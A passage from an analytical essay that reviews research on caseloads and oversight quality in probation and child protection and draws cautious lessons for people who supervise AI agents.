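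The Oklahoma figures also show how a low revocation rate can be misleading. Revocation means ending someone's probation, often by sending them to prison. Among people who started supervision before October 2006, well before the experiment, both groups of officers had revoked about 5.5% for technical violations. Among those who started after October 2007, the officers with smaller caseloads revoked 5.2%, while the officers with 106 cases revoked only 1.3%. The later group had less time to break the rules, but this was equally true under both groups of officers. The officers with 106 cases revoked fewer people even though, by the study's estimate, the people they supervised were arrested more often.

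Polk County, Iowa, gave everyone it supervised a risk score and generally placed those scoring 21 or more under intensive supervision. Researchers compared people just above the cut-off with people just below it, a method called regression discontinuity, because the two groups should be nearly alike except in how the agency treated them. The county's workload allowances let one officer supervise about 30 people intensively, or about 50 in the group below.

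Intensive supervision reduced the risk of a new arrest in the first six months by 26% (one-tailed p = .037). The reduction for property and violent crimes was 45%, and 37% in the longer follow-ups. The researchers found no strong evidence of more revocations for technical violations, although they could have missed a moderate increase with their sample.

The evidence for the 26% figure is weaker than it looks because it rests on a one-tailed test, which considers only whether recidivism fell. A two-tailed test, which also allows for a rise, would double the p-value to about .07, above the usual threshold of .05. Allowing for a rise matters because some earlier studies had found higher recidivism under intensive supervision. The six-month result for property and violent crime would still be narrowly significant.

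Intensive supervision changed more than the caseload. According to the agency, only more experienced or better-trained officers could take intensive cases, and a special team of four ran behaviour programmes for the men in this group. The analysis left out women, who were not eligible for those programmes. Near the cut-off, 25% of men under intensive supervision attended a programme for domestic abusers, compared with 8% of men below it. The 26% is therefore the effect of the whole package on men with scores near 21.

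Jalbert and colleagues made a second comparison further down the scale, where the special team was not involved. There the county allowed about 50 cases per officer above the cut-off and 100 below it. Closer supervision roughly halved new arrests for drug, property and violent crimes, but it reduced arrests of all kinds by about 11%, and that reduction was mostly not statistically significant.

In Colorado, the researchers applied the same design to four large districts and found no reduction in recidivism for people just above the cut-off for maximum supervision. They then found that the districts had not kept up evidence-based practice. One had trained its officers in case planning throughout the ten-year study period. Three had introduced motivational interviewing, a method of helping people find their own reasons to change, only in the final year, and the fourth had not introduced it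 at all. The state's total caseload had grown nearly eightfold since it first adopted these methods, and the state had dropped some of them to save money.

Jalbert and colleagues suggest that this explains the lack of effect. But supervision in Colorado also differed very little either side of the cut-off. Maximum supervision added 0.4 to 1.2 face-to-face meetings a year, which is unlikely to change results whatever training officers have. The records were also too incomplete to show exactly how many cases each officer had.

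If extra contact were enough by itself, the places that added most of it should have had the largest benefits. They did not:

| Place | Cases per officer | Extra meetings per person per year | New offending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Houston | Not reported | 25 | No reduction |
| Oklahoma City | 54 against 106 | 1.8 | About 30% lower over two years |
| Polk County | About 30 against 50 | 2.9 | 26% lower over six months |
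| Colorado | Smaller, sizes unknown | 0.4 to 1.2 | No reduction |

The meetings in the table are office visits for Oklahoma City and Polk County, and all face-to-face meetings for the other two. Houston's programme added about 25 meetings a year without reducing arrests, while Oklahoma City's officers added fewer than two a year and apparently prevented nearly a third of arrests. What happened during and after the meetings probably explains the difference, but the places also differed in many other ways, and the first and last studies were two decades apart. Jalbert and colleagues say they did not test evidence-based practice, because all the officers in each agency had similar training.

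### The 50-case finding in England and Wales

The probation inspectorate for England and Wales looked instead at the quality of officers' work. Between June 2018 and June 2019, its inspectors examined 3,308 cases and interviewed the officers responsible for nearly 2,000 of them. Ball and colleagues' finding that quality falls when officers have more than 50 cases is based on these inspections.

The statistical analysis behind this is in an earlier bulletin. Kenton and Moore (2020), in *Impact of organisational inputs upon the quality of delivery (probation services)*, used 1,965 cases in which inspectors had both examined the file and interviewed the officer. Two of the inspectors' judgements show the pattern:

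| Officer's caseload | Sentence carried out effectively | Work supported other people's safety |
|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | 90% | 66% |
| 21–30 | 86% | 61% |
| 31–40 | 85% | 62% |
| 41–50 | 79% | 54% |
| 51–60 | 72% | 45% |
| 61–70 | 72% | 47% |
| 71 or more | 68% | 37% |

In the first column, the largest single drop comes at 50 cases, but the drop at 40 is almost as big. In the second column, the largest comes at 70. Quality declines over the whole range, and 50 is a convenient cutoff within that decline. Ball and colleagues say there is no "magic number", although staff and senior managers broadly agreed that 50 to 60 cases was the most an officer could manage well. Caseloads also vary very widely across Europe, which is another reason not to apply the figure elsewhere.

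These percentages don't show that the caseloads caused the decline. Officers with many cases may have had harder ones, for example. Kenton and Moore tested this with regression models, which estimate the link between caseload and quality among otherwise similar cases. They considered the supervised person's age, gender, ethnicity, type of sentence, likelihood of reoffending and risk of serious harm, along with the officer's grade and answers to questions about skills, training and support. Harder cases don't seem to account for the pattern. Inspectors judged that officers had carried out the sentence effectively in 88% of cases with a high risk of serious harm, compared with 71% of low-risk cases.

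After these adjustments, larger caseloads were still modestly associated with worse delivery of the sentence. Each extra case reduced the odds of a positive judgement by about 1%, so ten extra cases reduced them by roughly 10%. That would lower the rate of positive judgements from 79%, the figure for officers with 41 to 50 cases, to about 77%, a much smaller fall than the one to 72% in the table.

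The final models for the other two judgements, on the safety of other people and on support for desistance (the process by which someone stops offending), did not include caseload. For desistance, the officer's own view of the workload was a better predictor than the number of cases. Inspectors gave a positive judgement in 64% of cases where the officer found the workload manageable and 53% where the officer did not, and the link remained after adjustment. This fits the earlier distinction between caseload and workload. It doesn't prove that caseload was irrelevant, because the models added variables one at a time according to their statistical significance. If overloaded officers also had less time for training or for building contacts with other services, those variables could have absorbed some of the effect of caseload.

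A more serious rival explanation is that officers with high caseloads may have worked for weaker organisations. At the time, private companies supervised most low- and medium-risk people, and the public probation service supervised those who posed a high risk of harm. Two-thirds of the companies' officers had more than 50 cases, compared with 5% of the public service's, so comparing officers above and below 50 largely means comparing the companies with the public service. Kenton and Moore do not list the organisation or the office among their controls. A shortage of money could have caused both high caseloads and poor work at a company, and cutting caseloads alone might then have helped less than the table suggests.

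Selection could bias the results in either direction. Large caseloads would look less harmful than they are if managers gave extra cases to their most capable officers, and more harmful if officers who struggled to complete their work accumulated cases. The inspectors who judged the cases also interviewed the officers, so hearing about an impossible workload could have influenced their judgement. Of the studies described here, only the American trials used randomisation to address selection, and they found no fall in arrests.

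### What officers could do with the time

The inspectorate also commissioned an evidence review from Manchester Metropolitan University. The reviewers sifted 3,202 papers and kept five that were relevant and rigorous enough, all of them American. According to Ball and colleagues, results were better with smaller caseloads in all five. In Maryland, probation officers in one programme had 55 cases instead of 100. Police rearrested 32% of the people these officers supervised, against 41% of the comparison group, and 20% violated their probation, against 29%.

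The review is less decisive than its five-out-of-five result suggests. Two of the studies covered specialist teams for people with mental illness, whose officers had extra training and worked differently as well as having fewer cases. One of two Connecticut programmes took people who were already on the point of a formal violation. The review compared that programme's 30% violation rate with an "expected" rate of 100%, which assumes that everyone in it would otherwise have had a violation. For the study by Jalbert and colleagues, one table in the bulletin gives Oklahoma City's caseloads and the next gives Polk County's results. A reader who combines them could easily conclude that halving caseloads from 106 to 54 cut recidivism by 25.5%, but the 25.5% comes from Polk County, where the comparison was different.

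Still, the review complicates the lesson of the 14-site trials. Ball and colleagues report that people supervised by officers with smaller caseloads had consistently fewer violations, although the researchers had expected more. Oklahoma City was an exception, with a higher revocation rate. A plausible reason for the general pattern is that an officer who discovers a relapse can arrange treatment instead of reporting a violation. Where treatment is available and officers know how to use it, closer supervision can reveal more problems and still lead to fewer formal violations.

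The English inspections had broadly similar results. Effective relationships with other agencies, such as the police, were the strongest predictor of whether an officer's work protected other people. Inspectors judged the work positively in 62% of cases where officers reported such relationships and 25% where they did not, a far larger gap than the one between officers with manageable and unmanageable workloads. Officers were describing the same cases that inspectors judged, so some may have blamed poor relationships for work that had gone badly. But a probation officer who suspects that someone is dangerous can do little without help from the police, housing services or a clinic.

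Smaller caseloads helped mainly where officers had something effective to do with the extra time. The same is probably true of AI agents, but the useful activities differ. Much of the benefit in probation probably came from changing people, through treatment or a relationship of trust. A long conversation with an AI agent won't usually improve its next run unless someone also changes its instructions, tools or training, so an overseer's extra time has to go into finding and correcting faults. An extra ten minutes per run is useful to an overseer who can rerun the agent's tests, check its sources or ask a specialist, but one who can only reread the agent's own summary will probably take longer to approve the same runs.

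## What staffing levels changed in child protection

None of the child protection studies described here assigned caseloads at random, so it is hard to separate the effect of workload from the effects of other conditions that accompany it. Child protection should otherwise be a good field for testing whether smaller caseloads improve oversight, because a worker who runs out of time may leave a child in danger, agencies have had recommended caseloads for decades, and governments hold records on millions of children.

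### A separate limit for each stage

In the United States, a case begins when someone, often a teacher or doctor, reports suspected abuse or neglect to a hotline. Agencies accept about 60 to 70% of these reports for investigation, according to *Child Protection in Response to Public Health Crises* (Suh, 2025). An investigator then assesses the family and "substantiates" the report if there is enough evidence. The agency may close the case, provide ongoing services while the child stays at home, or ask a court to place the child in foster care. After a placement, the agency tries to make the home safe enough for the child to return.

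These stages make different demands on a worker's time. Chapin Hall's *A Study of Child Protective Workload for the Administration of Children's Services* describes the stages in New York City, which commissioned the study under a 2018 law. An investigator has to complete a safety assessment within seven days, and investigations last 60 days on average. Workers who supervise families under a court order see each family about twice a month, go to court and keep in touch with schools and service providers. They start with a file and known problems, while an investigator may start with only an allegation.

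The Child Welfare League of America (CWLA), a national association that sets standards for this work, therefore recommends a lower limit for investigations than for ongoing services. Its numbers, which CWLA's *Recommended Caseload Standards* takes from a 1999 revision, are close to those of the Council on Accreditation, as Chen (2019), in *Caseload Standards & Weighting Methodologies*, reports them:

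| Stage | CWLA limit per worker | Council on Accreditation limit per worker |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation | 12 active cases a month | 12 open cases, with no more than 8 new ones a month |
| Ongoing services | 17 families | 15 to 18 families, with no more than 10 children placed away from home |

Some agencies set separate caseload limits for particular kinds of work. Under a court settlement, New Jersey limited adoption workers to 12 children each, according to Child Welfare Information Gateway's *Caseload and Workload Management* (2010).

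The Council's limit on new cases matters because the number of open cases also depends on how long each one lasts. On average, open cases equal new cases per month multiplied by the months each case stays open. A worker who takes 8 new investigations a month and closes each in six weeks will have 12 open. If each takes 60 days, as in New York, the worker will have about 16. The worker can get back to 12 by taking fewer new cases or by closing them sooner, and a count of open cases won't show which happened.

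### What the limits are based on

CWLA describes its caseload numbers as maximums and says that a number alone "is not sufficient". Its *Caseload & Workload* recommends that each agency also study its own workload and criticizes most people's practice of looking only at the number. The Council on Accreditation calls its caseload sizes "only a suggestion".

According to the Child Welfare Information Gateway, researchers doing a workload study usually measure how staff spend their time, then compare the results with estimates of how much time good work would take. Those estimates depend heavily on professional judgement. The study can show that a worker with 20 investigations doesn't have enough hours to do everything the agency requires, but it can't show whether children would be safer if the worker had 12.

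Chapin Hall reviewed the research and spoke to other agencies, but found no widely accepted caseload practice that rigorous studies had shown to make children safer. So the limits of 12 and 17 are sensible for planning, but neither is a measured point at which harm starts to rise. CWLA says it is replacing them with workload standards based on outcomes.

Setting separate limits for different stages is more useful for AI agents than the specific numbers 12 and 17, which are not suitable limits for them. An agent starting an unfamiliar task needs more attention than one that has done the same task correctly for a month. A company could therefore limit both how many new tasks an overseer takes on each day and how many agents run at once.

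### Why repeat reports are a poor measure of harm

Most researchers can't observe whether a child is harmed at home, so they count how often families return to the child protection system. The result depends greatly on what they count as a return. Esposito, Caldwell and colleagues (2025), in *Workforce and welfare*, counted further substantiated investigations in Quebec. *Lifetime rates and types of subsequent child protection system contact* followed children born in California in 2000 and counted every new referral. Chapin Hall used a much narrower definition in New York.

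| Place | Children studied | What counted as a return | Share who returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City | First investigated from 2015 | A new report within a year, with no services or placement in between | 2% |
| Quebec | First evaluated 2000–2017 | Another substantiated investigation before age 18 or the end of the study | 25% |
| California | First investigated for neglect alone and not permanently removed | Any new referral during childhood, even if the agency did not investigate it | 64% |

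These figures don't mean that California's families were 32 times as likely as New York's to harm their children again.

Even agencies that use the same definition are hard to compare, because a heavy workload can raise or lower the count. Closing cases too early leaves problems unsolved, so more families may return. But an agency that rejects new reports, or investigates them too hastily to find the evidence, will record fewer substantiated returns. Removing more children also lowers the count, because children in foster care are not at home to be the subject of another report about their parents.

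A better-staffed agency can reduce repeat harm to children and still record more of it if it substantiates a larger share of cases. Suppose harm recurs in 40 of every 100 families at an overstretched agency, which substantiates half of those cases. Its recorded recurrence rate is 20%. If a better-staffed agency reduces the true rate to 30 in 100 but substantiates 80% of the cases, its recorded rate is 24%. Counts of technical violations in probation can mislead in the same way.

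One check is to use information from outside the agency. *Better Together* (2025), a field experiment that gave child protection workers an algorithmic tool, compared repeat referrals with harm measured from hospital records. The two measures appeared to give different results, and the paper concluded that repeat referrals may be an "imperfect and noisy proxy" for children's welfare. Hospital records miss neglect and minor injuries, but they don't depend on whether a caseworker had time to investigate.

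### Staffing and families' return to the system

The largest study of staffing, by Esposito and colleagues, used Quebec records of 720,681 children, of whom 176,555 had a further substantiated investigation. After controlling for each area's socioeconomic vulnerability, they found that families were significantly more likely to have a further substantiated investigation in areas with fewer workers available to evaluate reports, relative to population.

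Adding staffing levels to the statistical model reduced its unexplained variation by 28.5%. Staffing therefore helped predict which families would return, but the 28.5% is not a reduction in recurrence and doesn't show how many returns another worker would prevent.

Staffing levels were far from random. An area that struggles to recruit caseworkers may also lack doctors, addiction treatment and childcare, any of which could explain why families return. The measure, workers per child, is also not quite a caseload, because an area with few reports could have few workers and still give each a light load. In the study's favour, better-staffed areas should, if anything, detect more repeat harm, but they recorded less, so closer detection can't explain the result.

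Chapin Hall looked for a similar link in New York using workers' time. It asked 2,403 staff how long they spent on each part of a typical case, and 57% responded. It then compared the average times for each local office with what happened to 164,539 children after their first investigation. Offices that spent more time on closing or transferring cases had fewer foster care placements and fewer repeat reports.

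The link with placements disappeared once the researchers controlled for the children's ages, the allegations and other features of the cases. The report is inconsistent about the other outcomes. One passage says no link with time remained significant after these controls, but the summary says time use affected service referrals and repeat reports. The report also warns against treating any of the links as causal. The offices' time use was not random, and an office average can't show whether a particular child's worker was rushed.

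Staff who discussed the results with the researchers suggested that ambiguity might matter more than complexity. A case involving a baby and a parent who uses drugs can be very serious but have clear facts, while a less serious allegation can take days to confirm or rule out. A workload model that gives extra time only to high-risk cases would not account for this. The same may be true of overseeing AI agents, since a person can reject an obviously dangerous action in seconds but may need an hour to check a plausible calculation.

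### What happened when workloads changed

New York also reduced caseloads at the private agencies that run much of its foster care. Wulczyn, Feldman and Huhr found in *Caseload Reductions in New York City* that once the agencies reached the new target, the rate at which children left care for permanent homes rose by 9%, and the median stay fell from 525 days to 475. They projected that going back to the old caseloads would leave 425 more children in care after five years, at a cost of $90 million over that period.

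This comes closer to testing the effect of caseload than the comparisons between areas do, because caseloads changed. But the city chose when to change them, as part of a wider strategy, so other changes made at the same time could have contributed. The outcome is also not a measure of safety. A worker with more time can arrange family visits and prepare for court sooner, which may well shorten a child's stay in care, but a shorter stay is an improvement only if the child goes to a safe home.

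Suh studied a workload increase that the agencies did not choose. In 2010 the maker of OxyContin, a prescription opioid, changed the pill to make it harder to crush and misuse. Many users switched to heroin and other illegal opioids, and overdoses rose. Places with more OxyContin misuse or more high-risk prescriptions before 2010 were more exposed to the change, so Suh compared how outcomes changed there with how they changed in less exposed places.

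The two figures below are effects for 2014 to 2016 in places where exposure was one standard deviation higher. They come from separate analyses of states and counties.

- Reports accepted for investigation rose by 14% and 23%, relative to the number of children.
- The number of children whom agencies left at home and then investigated again within six months rose by 37% and 42%, also relative to the number of children.
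- Per 1,000 investigations, the number of these children rose by 8% and 10%.

Foster care placements per 1,000 investigations did not change. Suh interprets the children left at home and investigated again as missed cases, and argues that agencies decided as before even though more of the children were at risk. Federal funding spent per investigation fell by 8%, and the part of foster care spending that covers caseworkers' salaries, training and case planning fell by 15%.

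Suh's design comes closest to random assignment, because no agency decided when the pill would change or how many people nearby misused it. But the change made homes more dangerous as well as adding to the workload, so more children would probably have come back even if every investigator had kept the same caseload. Suh also measured money per investigation, which is only a rough guide to how many cases each worker had. The study is good evidence that agencies failed to keep up with rising danger, but weaker evidence that workload was the reason.

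### Experience and the hardest cases

Workload may also affect outcomes through the caseworkers themselves. In *CPS Case Intensity, Workload, and Outcomes*, Zhou, McClanahan and Zhang (2026) linked child protection records from 2017 to 2024 in one US state to the caseworkers who handled them. Using models that accounted for the child, the case, the worker and the region, they found that workers' experience and time in their current role affected outcomes. The strongest predictors of deeper involvement with child protection, such as foster care, were the child's age, the number of people accused and their relationship to the child.

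Their conference abstract doesn't report the size or direction of the effect of experience, or whether caseload size affected what happened to children. It does report that workload rises when an investigation leads to a placement. So if other studies find that busy workers remove more children, the removals may have caused the extra work.

The way supervisors assign cases can also overload experienced workers. *Improving and Balancing Task Allocation with Market Design* (2026) describes a survey in which some supervisors gave cases to workers in turn, while others tried to equalise the number of cases, the number of children or the difficulty. Difficult cases often went to experienced workers, whom respondents described as "overwhelmed" by getting them repeatedly. New York also tends to give its more experienced staff the harder cases, and has them guide colleagues too. A participant in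 a Connecticut time study, quoted by Chen, said, "If you do good work, you get more and more work".

This practice could explain an unexpected result in *Caseload and Workload Considerations in Public Child Welfare* (Lawrence, Leake and colleagues, 2017), a survey of 2,157 caseworkers in three states that used about 1,840 of the responses in its main analyses. Experienced staff reported high time pressure whatever their caseload, while newer staff felt more pressure as their caseloads grew. The researchers had expected experienced staff to feel less pressure from a large caseload.

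Across all the workers, the correlation between caseload and time pressure was 0.20, so caseload accounted for only about 4% of the variation in pressure. Workers reported both measures themselves, and caseloads were not randomly assigned. Still, a cap on cases would probably do little for an experienced worker who has the ten most difficult families in the office. A company may create the same problem by giving its best overseer the riskiest AI agents and asking that person to help everyone else.

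The survey is less reliable as a measure of how many workers exceed the recommended limit. The average caseload was 17 families, and 72% of workers had more than 12, which Lawrence and colleagues treat as CWLA's limit. But CWLA's limit is 12 for investigations and 17 for ongoing services, so a worker providing ongoing services with the average caseload would be at the limit.

### Turnover and lost knowledge of the case

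*Characteristics of the Front-Line Child Welfare Workforce* (Edwards and Wildeman, 2018) used national records to trace 139,921 caseworkers in 46 states between 2003 and 2015. The median worker received 55 cases a year, and a tenth received more than 130. The median time between a worker's first and last case was 1.8 years. In the median state, between 14% and 22% of caseworkers left each year, depending on how many had been promoted to supervisor.

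The 55 cases are a year's total, so they can't be compared directly with a limit of 12 open at once. If every case were an investigation lasting 60 days, a worker with 55 a year would have about 9 open at a time, which is within the limit. A worker with 130 would have about 21. These conversions are rough because the records don't include closing dates and some workers may have provided ongoing services.

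The figure of 1.8 years also makes the workforce look less experienced than it was on a typical day. In an office with two desks, one worker might stay at the first for 12 years while six others each spend two years at the second. Their median time in the job would be two years, but on any given day one of the two people in the office would be the worker who stays for 12. Edwards and Wildeman's figure is also too low because their records missed cases before 2003 and after 2015, and because workers who moved to jobs without cases appeared to have left.

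Even so, many families will have had a change of worker, and a new worker may make a different decision about the same family. Doyle (2007) studied investigators who were assigned families in rotation, so the matching was close to random. Children assigned to investigators who removed more children were more likely to enter foster care. This result doesn't measure the effect of handovers, but it shows that the choice of worker can affect whether a child enters foster care.

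According to research cited by Edwards and Wildeman, experienced workers tend to favour keeping families together, while newer ones put more weight on the child's immediate safety. Replacing an experienced worker with a new one could therefore make the child's removal more likely even if nothing at home has changed. Neither approach is always right, and a new worker may notice a danger that the previous one had come to accept.

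A handover also loses knowledge that nobody wrote down. A new worker who sees one cancelled visit may not know that the mother always cancels when a violent former partner is back. Ulster University's *Report on Moral and Fiscal Impact of Social Worker Turnover* associates turnover with weaker trust and delayed decisions. The University of Minnesota's *Child Maltreatment Re-reporting, Recurrence, and Foster Care Re-entry in Hennepin County* (2022) recommends that each family have one consistent main caseworker. Children whose cases pass through several workers tend to stay in care longer, but the extra workers may not be the cause, because a long stay also gives more time for workers to leave.

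High caseloads could also harm children through turnover, if overloaded workers leave and their cases go to colleagues who don't know the families and are now busier. Workers often blame high caseloads when they leave, but research summarised by Chen tends to find that those who left did not have more cases than average, which weakens the argument. How heavy the work felt may have mattered more than the number of cases, which would fit the survey of time pressure.

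The same loss of knowledge can happen when overseers of AI agents change shifts. The logs record what each agent did, but not which agents the previous overseer had begun to distrust, or why. Unlike a family, an agent doesn't need to build trust with a new overseer, so a good written handover should make up for more of the loss than it would in child protection.

### Weaker evidence than in probation

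The evidence on caseloads is weaker in child protection than in probation, which has the randomised 14-site trials and the deliberate halving of some officers' caseloads in Oklahoma City. The child protection studies mostly compare areas or periods that also differed in other ways.

Their much larger samples don't solve this problem. Data on Quebec's 720,681 children give a precise estimate of how often families return. But staffing varied only between areas and years, so thousands of children in the same area and year provide little more information about staffing's effect than a few hundred would.

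The outcome measured in child protection is also less independent of staffing than the one in probation. Police make most of the arrests used to judge probation, and a probation officer's caseload has limited influence on those arrests. In child protection, the agency whose staffing is being studied decides whether to investigate a repeat report and whether to substantiate it, so a staff shortage can affect both how much harm occurs and how much of it is recorded.

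*Mechanism Reform* uses the fact that American agencies have assigned investigators to cases effectively at random. This randomises who investigates a family but not how busy that person is, and some investigators may have more open cases because they work slowly. A better study could compare families who reached the same investigator in busy and quiet weeks, using hospital records to measure harm. It would still have to allow for weeks when the whole office was busy because more children were in danger. A company could avoid that last problem with AI agents by randomly changing how many agents each person oversees from week to week while keeping the mix of tasks the same.

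## How warning signs are missed

Comparing well-staffed offices with badly staffed ones shows how results vary with workload. It doesn't show how an overseer with the relevant facts within reach still fails to prevent harm. Reviews of individual disasters and routine inspections of case files are better evidence on that. A warning sign can get lost at any of five steps:

1. Nobody requests the information.
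2. The information arrives, but nobody reads it.
3. Someone reads it but doesn't connect it with other facts.
4. Someone understands it but doesn't act on it.
5. Someone acts on it, but no manager checks whether the action was right.

Small declines at several steps add up. If each of the first four steps succeeds 95% of the time, 81% of signs get through all four. Suppose a heavier workload cuts each success rate to 90%. Only 66% then get through, so the share of signs lost rises from 19% to 34%, although no single step looks much worse. If managers check half the cases and recognise half of the missed signs in them, the final loss is about 26%. These figures assume that failures at different steps are independent. In practice, a rushed officer probably fails at several steps in the same case, which would concentrate the failures in fewer cases.

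The same five failures can happen with AI agents:

| Step | Example with AI agents |
|---|---|
| Not requested | The overseer reads the agent's summary and never asks for the log |
| Not read | An alert goes to a channel that nobody opens |
| Not connected | Three agents each report a small permission error, and nobody sees that the cause is the same |
| Not acted on | The overseer suspects a fault but lets the run finish to meet a deadline |
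| Not checked | The overseer rewrites the agent's instructions, and no manager asks whether that solved the problem |

Extra time helps with some causes of missed warnings more than others. An overseer with a free hour can read a neglected alert, but the hour helps little if no log was kept.

### Two official reviews

In September 2021 Damien Bendall murdered his pregnant partner, Terri Harris, her two children and her daughter's friend at Ms Harris's home in Derbyshire. He was on probation under a suspended sentence for arson, with a curfew at that address. The probation inspectorate published an independent review in 2023.

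The court report proposed a curfew at Ms Harris's home without the necessary enquiries about domestic abuse and the safety of the children. It also failed to connect Bendall's history of violence to his risk ratings, which were medium for the public and low for partners and children when his history pointed to a higher rating. The service then gave the case to inexperienced staff, and managers did not correct the mistake. HM Inspectorate of Probation's *The role of the senior probation officer and management oversight* (2024) reports that the wrong assessment in the court report harmed the later management of the case. It also reports that the reviews of Bendall and another murderer, Jordan McSweeney, raised concerns about the oversight of casework and the workload of senior probation officers, who manage probation staff.

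After the Bendall review, probation regions required someone to check every court report before it reached the court. A senior officer checks reports on people rated high risk, while colleagues check each other's reports on those rated medium risk. The level of scrutiny therefore depends on the rating, which may itself be wrong. A report like Bendall's, with a medium rating, could go to a colleague of the same grade as its author. Oral reports get no check beyond a conversation.

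Star Hobson was 16 months old when her mother's partner murdered her in Keighley, near Bradford, in September 2020. The Child Safeguarding Practice Review Panel reviewed her case and that of six-year-old Arthur Labinjo-Hughes in *Child Protection in England* (2022). Relatives and friends had referred Star to children's services five times in 2020, and social workers closed her case about a week before she died.

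Here people had sent the information without being asked, and the main failure was in connecting it. The panel found that assessments were superficial and did not deal properly with repeated concerns from different family members. The agencies also failed to act, because they did not hold the joint discussions that should have followed the referrals. The panel described Bradford's children's social care service as in turmoil in 2020, with working conditions that made good decisions very difficult. That describes the whole service, so it doesn't establish what a particular social worker would have done with fewer cases.

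### Risk assessment across England and Wales

The two cases might be exceptional, but inspections of ordinary cases find similar weaknesses. According to National Audit Office figures reported in Inside Time's *Probation Service standards have declined, says watchdog*, officers had adequately assessed the risk of harm in only 28% of cases in 2024, compared with 60% in 2018–19. The government merged the private probation companies into the public service between those dates, so the two figures cover differently organised services, but a fall of more than half is hard to attribute to that change alone.

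Later inspections found little improvement. HM Inspectorate of Probation's *Annual Report 2026* (2026) found that about two-thirds of cases fell short of the public protection standards, and that in some areas fewer than one in five met them. The inspectorate then paused its normal programme to examine public protection in all 12 regions. Of the regions it had inspected by March 2026, two had earlier scores for comparison, and both had improved, but not enough. When these regional inspections ended, HM Inspectorate of Probation's *National findings* (2026) still described too many missed opportunities to recognise patterns of harmful behaviour and respond to growing danger. The chief inspector blamed staff shortages, turnover, inexperience and constant changes of policy rather than frontline staff.

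The regional inspections give a better idea of where signs get lost.

In one local probation unit, Stockton and Hartlepool, officers had failed to make domestic abuse enquiries in only 4 of 45 cases and child safeguarding enquiries in only 2, so a manager counting enquiries would have seen little wrong. But HM Inspectorate of Probation's *An inspection of probation services in Stockton and Hartlepool PDU* describes requests that gave an old address, left out a potential victim or did not make clear which period they covered. Police also limited their answers to the previous 12 months, so a reply that reported nothing was almost meaningless for someone who had spent that year in prison.

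A regular supply of information can also discourage people from requesting more. HM Inspectorate of Probation's *Dynamic Inspection of Public Protection in South Central region* describes how police sent probation staff weekly lists of arrests. Inspectors warned that staff might rely on the lists too much, because less experienced probation officers were not asking police what else they knew. An officer who sees no arrest on the list may conclude that nothing has happened, even if a neighbour has called the police three times.

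HM Inspectorate of Probation's *Dynamic Inspection of Public Protection in West Midlands region* found information on domestic abuse in every case inspected, and the information was good enough in 88% of the relevant assessments. Officers had analysed it sufficiently in only 29 of 52 (56%). For child safeguarding, they had done so in 31 of 62. This suggests that officers had less trouble obtaining the facts than using them, at least for domestic abuse.

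If an assessment ignores a document in the file, that alone doesn't show whether the officer failed to read the document or read it without seeing its importance. The difference matters because an officer who had no time to read needs fewer cases, while one who read a police report and thought it irrelevant needs training or a second opinion. With AI agents, a company can tell the two apart more easily by recording whether the overseer opened the log before approving a run.

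In almost two-thirds of the relevant South Central cases, probation officers did not work properly with children's services even though someone had identified a possible risk. They had not made home visits in more than half the cases. In the West Midlands, some planned checks on sexual and violent offenders, such as examining their devices or visiting them jointly with police, never took place. Inspectors often attributed the missed checks to staff turnover and confusion over whether police or probation was responsible.

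When someone on probation is charged with murder, rape or another very serious crime, which the service calls a serious further offence, the probation region reviews its own handling of the case. The inspectorate checks about a fifth of these reviews. There were 872 notifications of such charges in 2024–25, 13% more than the year before. In 91% of the 90 reviews covered by HM Inspectorate of Probation's *Annual Report 2025* (2025), the service had assessed the risk of serious harm inaccurately. That includes cases where the overall level was right but the officer had misjudged who was in danger or how.

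Excessive workload is one of nine explanations that the inspectorate gives for inaccurate assessments. It can lead officers to complete an assessment late or in a hurry, skip a later review, or leave the assessment to a colleague who doesn't know the case. Most of the other explanations, such as poor training, accepting what the person says without checking it, and focusing on the most obvious danger and missing others, could occur at any workload.

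### How managers check officers' work

A manager's check should catch some of these mistakes but usually doesn't. Between 2021 and 2023, inspectors looked at 1,629 probation cases that needed management oversight and found it insufficient, ineffective or absent in 72% of them. HM Inspectorate of Probation followed up with a study of senior probation officers, visiting five regions and receiving 392 survey responses from the officers.

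The probation service planned for each senior officer in a team supervising people on probation to manage the equivalent of 10 full-time staff. Teams with part-time staff could be larger, and inspectors met managers with as many as 15 staff. Yet when the inspectors compared local units, they found no clear relationship between the number of staff per manager and the quality of oversight.

Inspectors thought the range of a manager's duties mattered more than the size of the team. In the month before the survey, 62% of senior officers had dealt with building problems, such as broken toilets or heating. They also handled sickness, poor performance and complaints. Only 17% of those managing supervision teams said they had time to oversee cases effectively. A manager with eight staff who also handles building repairs may do less checking than one with 12 staff and an office administrator.

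Limited meeting time explains much of what happens next. Suppose a manager has 10 officers with 50 cases each, meets each officer for an hour every six weeks, and spends 15 minutes on each case they discuss. Each round of meetings covers 40 of the team's 500 cases, so getting through all of them takes 75 weeks. In practice it would take longer, because meetings also have to cover the officer's wellbeing, performance and training.

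Probation officers generally chose which cases to discuss with senior officers, who mostly examined a case only when an officer raised a concern about it. HM Inspectorate of Probation's *Too many demands on senior probation officers overseeing probation work, inspection finds* (2024) attributes this reactive approach to workload pressure and confusion about policy.

When managers rely on officers to raise concerns, they can help an officer who recognises a danger but is unsure what to do. They can't catch earlier failures this way, because an officer who never requested a police report, or didn't see its importance, has no concern to raise. The cases managers most need to see are therefore among the least likely to reach them. Oversight of AI agents has the same weakness when people review only the actions that agents choose to escalate.

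The service had tried to solve this with the touch points model, under which a manager looks at every case at some stage. An internal review found that these scheduled discussions improved the work in 27% of cases, compared with 50% when a manager responded to a growing risk. The service's reviewers recommended replacing the model with something more flexible. But the comparison is biased against scheduled checks, because cases in which risk is growing have more to improve. Improving 27% of cases through scheduled checks is a reasonable result, and some of those cases might never have reached a manager otherwise.

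Other checks mostly covered paperwork. In 2020 senior officers spent about a third of their time countersigning risk assessments. Countersigning checks the quality of the document at that point, and doesn't necessarily show whether the officer later carried out the plan. The service also had a fuller review of how an officer had handled a case, but each review took an hour and a half and the plan was to do one per officer per year, which is 2% of a caseload of 50.

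Fear also added to managers' workload. Officers in the English regions asked managers to record their approval of decisions, as protection in case someone the officers supervised committed a serious crime. One said it would ensure "we're all on Panorama together", referring to a BBC investigative programme. Managers who received these requests by email or at the door had little time to think about them. A log full of approvals may therefore reflect how anxious staff are and be a poor guide to how much checking took place.

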